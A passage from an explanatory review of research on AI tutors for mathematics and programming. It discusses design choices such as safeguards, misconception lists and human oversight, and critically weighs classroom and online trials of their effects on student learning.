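Other safeguards check what the tutor itself writes. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues chose a tutor with such safeguards because GPT-4o without them had gone wrong in some way on 6 of 30 problems. But raters' preferences were similar when they repeated part of the comparison using GPT-4o without safeguards. Safeguards can make a tutor more accurate without making it seem better to raters, which is another reason not to rely on ratings alone.

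A developer can also give the tutor a list of known misconceptions. Models often make different mistakes from students, so a model's errors are an unreliable guide to what a student is thinking. Li, Morley and Zaki propose multiple-choice questions with a separate follow-up for each wrong answer. For 1/4 + 1/3, a student who chose 2/7 would get a different follow-up from one who chose 2/12. A student who chose the right answer would have to explain the steps, which could reveal faulty reasoning.

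They have not yet shown that this works. In their proposed test, one model would produce wrong answers from a list of misconceptions and another would try to identify them. Success would show that a tutor can recognise the mistakes on the list when a model expresses them. Real students also have ideas that no list contains, as Li, Morley and Zaki acknowledge. A safer tutor would treat the list as possibilities and ask the student a question to choose between them.

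### Improving the response

Training on examples of good tutoring can make a model more likely to support a student's method. Cen and Sonkar trained Gemma 4 12B on artificial conversations in which the tutor opened with a question, helped the student finish their own solution, and only then introduced a faster one. On problems not used in training, this raised how often the model supported the student's method from 51% to 61% when the student's reason was correct, and from 42% to 60% when it was mistaken. The trained models also moved students towards faster solutions more often.

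Giving the model a list of correct solutions during training, or during both training and tutoring, did not clearly improve on this. Those versions had support rates of 52% and 57% with a correct reason, and 61% and 62% with a mistaken one. A list of alternatives seems to help less than examples of when to use them. Even the trained tutors redirected the student in about four of every ten conversations, and the study did not test them with real learners.

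Instructions can also change how much a tutor presses for reasons. In a trial on the Eedi platform, a model was instructed to use Socratic questioning, which leads students to examine their own thinking through questions. Eedi suggests that this helped, because its human tutors tended to identify a misconception and fix it as quickly as possible. One of them said that the model gave the kind of feedback they would give with more time. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found the reverse pattern, so models may press too little by default but be able to press more when instructed. Eedi's explanation is a hypothesis, since the trial did not compare the same model with and without the instruction.

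Asking more questions can also make tutoring worse. Li, Morley and Zaki give the example of a student who cannot factor a quadratic expression. The tutor keeps asking for two numbers whose product is the last term and whose sum is the coefficient of x. A student who does not understand the question, or has no idea where to begin, needs an example or a direct explanation instead. To choose the right response, the tutor has to detect that its last question did not help.

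### Keeping a person in the conversation

A human tutor can supply some of that judgement. In the Eedi trial, people checked every message the model drafted and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* described a case where a student's emoji seemed to show confusion about where an 8 had come from, and argued that a person would have noticed the confusion and explained the 8.

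Tutor CoPilot leaves more of the choice to the human tutor, offering three possible replies that the tutor can use, edit or replace with new suggestions. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, tutors who had these suggestions were 10 percentage points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking in a randomised study with 1,000 elementary-school students. Models often do too little of this when they reply to students themselves.

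These arrangements address the difficulty of judging a student's reaction, but they make it harder to tell how good the model is alone. The same commenter on Eedi's article noted that a student whose tutor checks each of the model's messages has the benefit of two tutors. The person may catch the model's mistakes before the student sees them, so good results from the pair are not evidence that the model would do as well unsupervised.

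## What trials with students show

A tutor can write good messages without the student learning anything, so researchers also test what students can do on their own afterwards. The differences between models and students suggest that a model tutor could fail in several ways. A model that solves nearly every problem can do the student's work for them. It may misread the cause of a mistake or set problems at the wrong level. Students who don't know what to ask may hardly use it.

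### What counts as evidence

A trial can show that a tutor causes learning only if it assigns students to use the tutor at random and later tests them without it. Random assignment is needed because keen students are more likely to use a tutor. To show why the tutor works, the trial must also compare groups whose tutors differ in only one feature. Few trials meet all of these conditions.

Some studies have no comparison group and don't test students afterwards. In *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot*, for example, Hashmi and Rebello (2025) had 150 students work through a problem about a human cannonball with a chatbot that asked guiding questions. The students typically rated its help with knowledge-based skills at 4 out of 5, but the study's only measure of performance was the grade each student expected to get.

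A large sample doesn't make up for a lack of random assignment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores) higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. The students who practised more may have been more motivated, which could explain the difference.

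### When the chatbot does the work

The best evidence that a model can replace a student's effort comes from a trial reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). About 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions (Ramirez, 2026). One group had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, another had a restricted version that gave hints, and a third had only a textbook and notes.

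During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students with the textbook, and students with the restricted chatbot scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the restricted chatbot group did about as well as the textbook group.

Both chatbots used the same model, GPT-4, so the difference on the exam came from how the researchers had set them up. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem, because students can copy its answers just as easily and have less reason to check them.

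It is less clear why the restricted chatbot produced no gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised the chatbot would not give them the answers.

### Three trials in ordinary classes

Three trials with results published in 2026 compared classes that had an AI tutor with classes that did not. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which Jing Liu and colleagues ran at the University of Maryland.

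| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, grades 7 and 8 | Students in remedial mathematics in 18 middle schools | Classes of 30 university instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Tutor | Google's Gemini in Guided Learning mode | Khanmigo, with Khan Academy exercises | The university's own AI assistant |
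| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other practice software | The same courses without the assistant |
| Result, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | About +0.06 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 in final grades |

A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate from Sierra Leone is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also measured the effect of the whole lesson design, not just Gemini. Teachers planned each lesson and wrote starter questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but taught as usual.

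Students in Sierra Leone rarely used Gemini to avoid work. Only 5% of their conversations focused on getting direct answers, and 69% of students used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers requested. But no group had a version that gave answers freely, so the trial does not test whether withholding answers helped.

Stronger students gained more, with each extra standard deviation in starting score adding 0.195 to the effect. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below. The researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker students back.

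A trial in Tennessee randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to ask questions instead of giving answers. The gain was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 standard deviations in the second, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could be due to chance. Students gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used practice time most efficiently, so practice alone could explain the whole gain in Tennessee.

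The Maryland result fits the concern that a tutor can replace students' effort, and Barshay reports that engagement fell as well as grades. But the trial compared having the assistant with not having it, so it cannot show why engagement and grades fell. Final grades also measure learning less directly than a common test, because instructors mark differently. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few unusual classes could greatly affect the result.

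### Getting students to use a tutor

Low use is the best-documented problem in the Tennessee trial. Oreopoulos and Low examined the messages of 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days. After making a mistake during an exercise, the median student asked for help or replied to the tutor only 17% of the time.

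Most messages also gave the tutor little information about a student's thinking, which would have limited even a tutor that was good at diagnosing mistakes. About 39% were bare answers to its questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, while only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student answered "idk" when Khanmigo asked what they noticed about the hands of some clocks.

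In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor's chat window open automatically, but students did not write noticeably more.

Researchers at Stanford had a similar problem with an AI tutor for literacy. Students were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), one of the researchers says students used the tutor too little to show whether it worked. Encouragement from human tutors increased the time students spent on it but not their achievement.

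Structured practice can produce large gains without an AI tutor. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes a programme in India that set aside class time for Khan Academy and supervised its use. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks.

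Another way to increase use is to start the conversation for the student. In the Eedi trial, a chat opened when a wrong answer suggested a misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that students solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after help from the model, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 students. People also checked the model's messages, so the trial is evidence only for supervised tutoring.

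### Helping students after a mistake

A trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues isolated the tutor's effect better than the Khanmigo trial did. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district used a mathematics platform called NUMI for one class period and took a short test about a week later. All of them had videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomized which students also had an AI tutor and which had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

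After the tutor guided them through a mistake, students were more likely to get the next question right, but took longer to do so. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of question they had practised. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of the practice itself. On a matching question from a topic they had not practised, the tutor made essentially no difference.

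The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but on its own it did not improve results a week later. Some students may have reached three in a row through repetition or lucky guesses, without learning much that lasted.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared different kinds of help after a mistake. They recruited 400 adults online who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave each three similar problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing surrounds a rectangular yard with sides x and y, except for a 10-foot gate. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

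After each problem, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a standard explanation, and a third got both of these and an explanation from Gemini 3.5 Flash of any error they had made. The fourth group got questions from the same model instead of the answer, until the person corrected the equation or the conversation reached a limit.

One participant in the fourth group wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side because of the gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. But when the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed a whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation.

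| Help after each answer | Average score on harder versions of the practised problems | Average practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Equation and standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Guided correction | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

The guided correction group beat the average of the two explanation groups by 0.24 standard deviations. People in that group found the session less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. But guided correction gave no detectable advantage on a problem type they had not practised or on one that combined several features. The researchers had predicted no benefit for learning, and the difference only just reached statistical significance, so the result needs repeating.

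Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether diagnosis matters. Telling people what was wrong with their equation did not help detectably more than a standard explanation. Adding an explanation to the correct equation did not reliably improve scores either, although people rated feedback with an explanation as more effective. People could already compare their equation with the correct one and find a missing term, so a personal explanation may have added little. A misconception that is harder to see might need more explanation. The guided tutor also used some diagnosis, because it had to choose a question that suited the mistake.

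The trial did not isolate why guided correction worked. Students in the guided correction group got another attempt, smaller questions, personal feedback and six more minutes. The other groups could have done two or three more problems in that time. Asher and colleagues suggest giving every group the same amount of time in a future trial.

A physics trial suggests that students can benefit from discussing their mistakes with a model, even an unreliable one. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave students a test of basic mechanics and then had them talk with GPT-4o. One group discussed the questions they had got wrong, while the other discussed the history of physics. The researchers told students to treat the model as a peer who could be wrong up to 40% of the time. Both groups averaged about 51% on the first test. On another test right after the conversation,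 the group that discussed its mistakes averaged 73% and the other group 63%.

The analysis of 141 students provides reasonable evidence that discussing mistakes with the model was better than discussing something unrelated. It does not show that calling the model a peer helped, because both groups received the same warning and neither used a model presented as an expert. The trial also did not compare the model with a textbook or a classmate.

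### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also help by setting problems at the right level. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, using a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort. One group worked through each module's problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other group.

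The algorithm considers many possible descriptions of a student, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a highest level the student could reach. After each problem, it gives more weight to the descriptions that best match what the student did. It then simulates different sequences of problems and picks the next difficulty level from the most promising one.

Students rarely get code right the first time, so a wrong first attempt reveals little about what they know. A language model therefore estimates how many serious attempts they made, ignoring changes such as added spaces. It also rates their conversations with the chatbot, giving a higher rating for asking how two commands differ than for asking for the answer.

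Among the 770 students in the analysis, those who had the adaptive order scored an average of 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without digital devices. Chung and colleagues convert this to six to nine months of schooling, based on a typical gain of 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. Chung acknowledged in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

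Beginners gained 0.22, while students with some experience of Python gained almost nothing. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Sierra Leone, where stronger students gained more. That trial compared lessons with and without Gemini, whereas all the students in Taipei had a chatbot. A fixed order may suit experienced students well enough but get difficult too quickly for beginners.

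This is the strongest evidence in these trials that choosing the right difficulty matters. It does not show whether the language model's judgements were necessary, because the other group had a fixed order. Older tutoring programs adapted difficulty using right and wrong answers, and comparing the model with one of them would show whether analysing conversations and code improves the choice.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for almost all of the gain. But the researchers had not assigned engagement at random, so something else may have increased both engagement and exam scores. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered for the course, and they may have been more willing to persist than students in a typical class.

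### Why the results differ

Results vary partly because the comparison groups received different support. Usual lessons in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, may be easier to improve on than remedial sessions in Tennessee, where many comparison students already used practice software. In the NUMI trial, students without the AI tutor still got worked solutions after their mistakes, so the tutor had less to add.

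How much students use the tutor also matters. Oreopoulos and Low cite a small Harvard trial in which an AI tutor roughly doubled physics students' gains on a test right after the lesson, compared with an active-learning class. Students in that trial had to use the tutor because it taught the lesson, whereas Khanmigo was available beside the exercises and students could ignore it.

The tests differed too. Asher and colleagues tested people minutes after practice, mostly on harder versions of the same problems. The Tennessee trial used a broad mathematics test at the end of each term, and even a useful tutoring session would have only a small effect on scores on such a test.

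Most of the trials changed several things at once, such as the lesson plan, the software and the time spent practising. Records of how students used a tutor can suggest which part mattered, but students who use it well may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

None of these trials varied the accuracy of the tutor's diagnosis. Researchers could test its effect directly by giving two groups the same tutor and problems, but telling one group's tutor which misconception a teacher had found in each student's work. If that group did better on a later test without the tutor, the difference in scores would show how much poor diagnosis had reduced the other group's learning.
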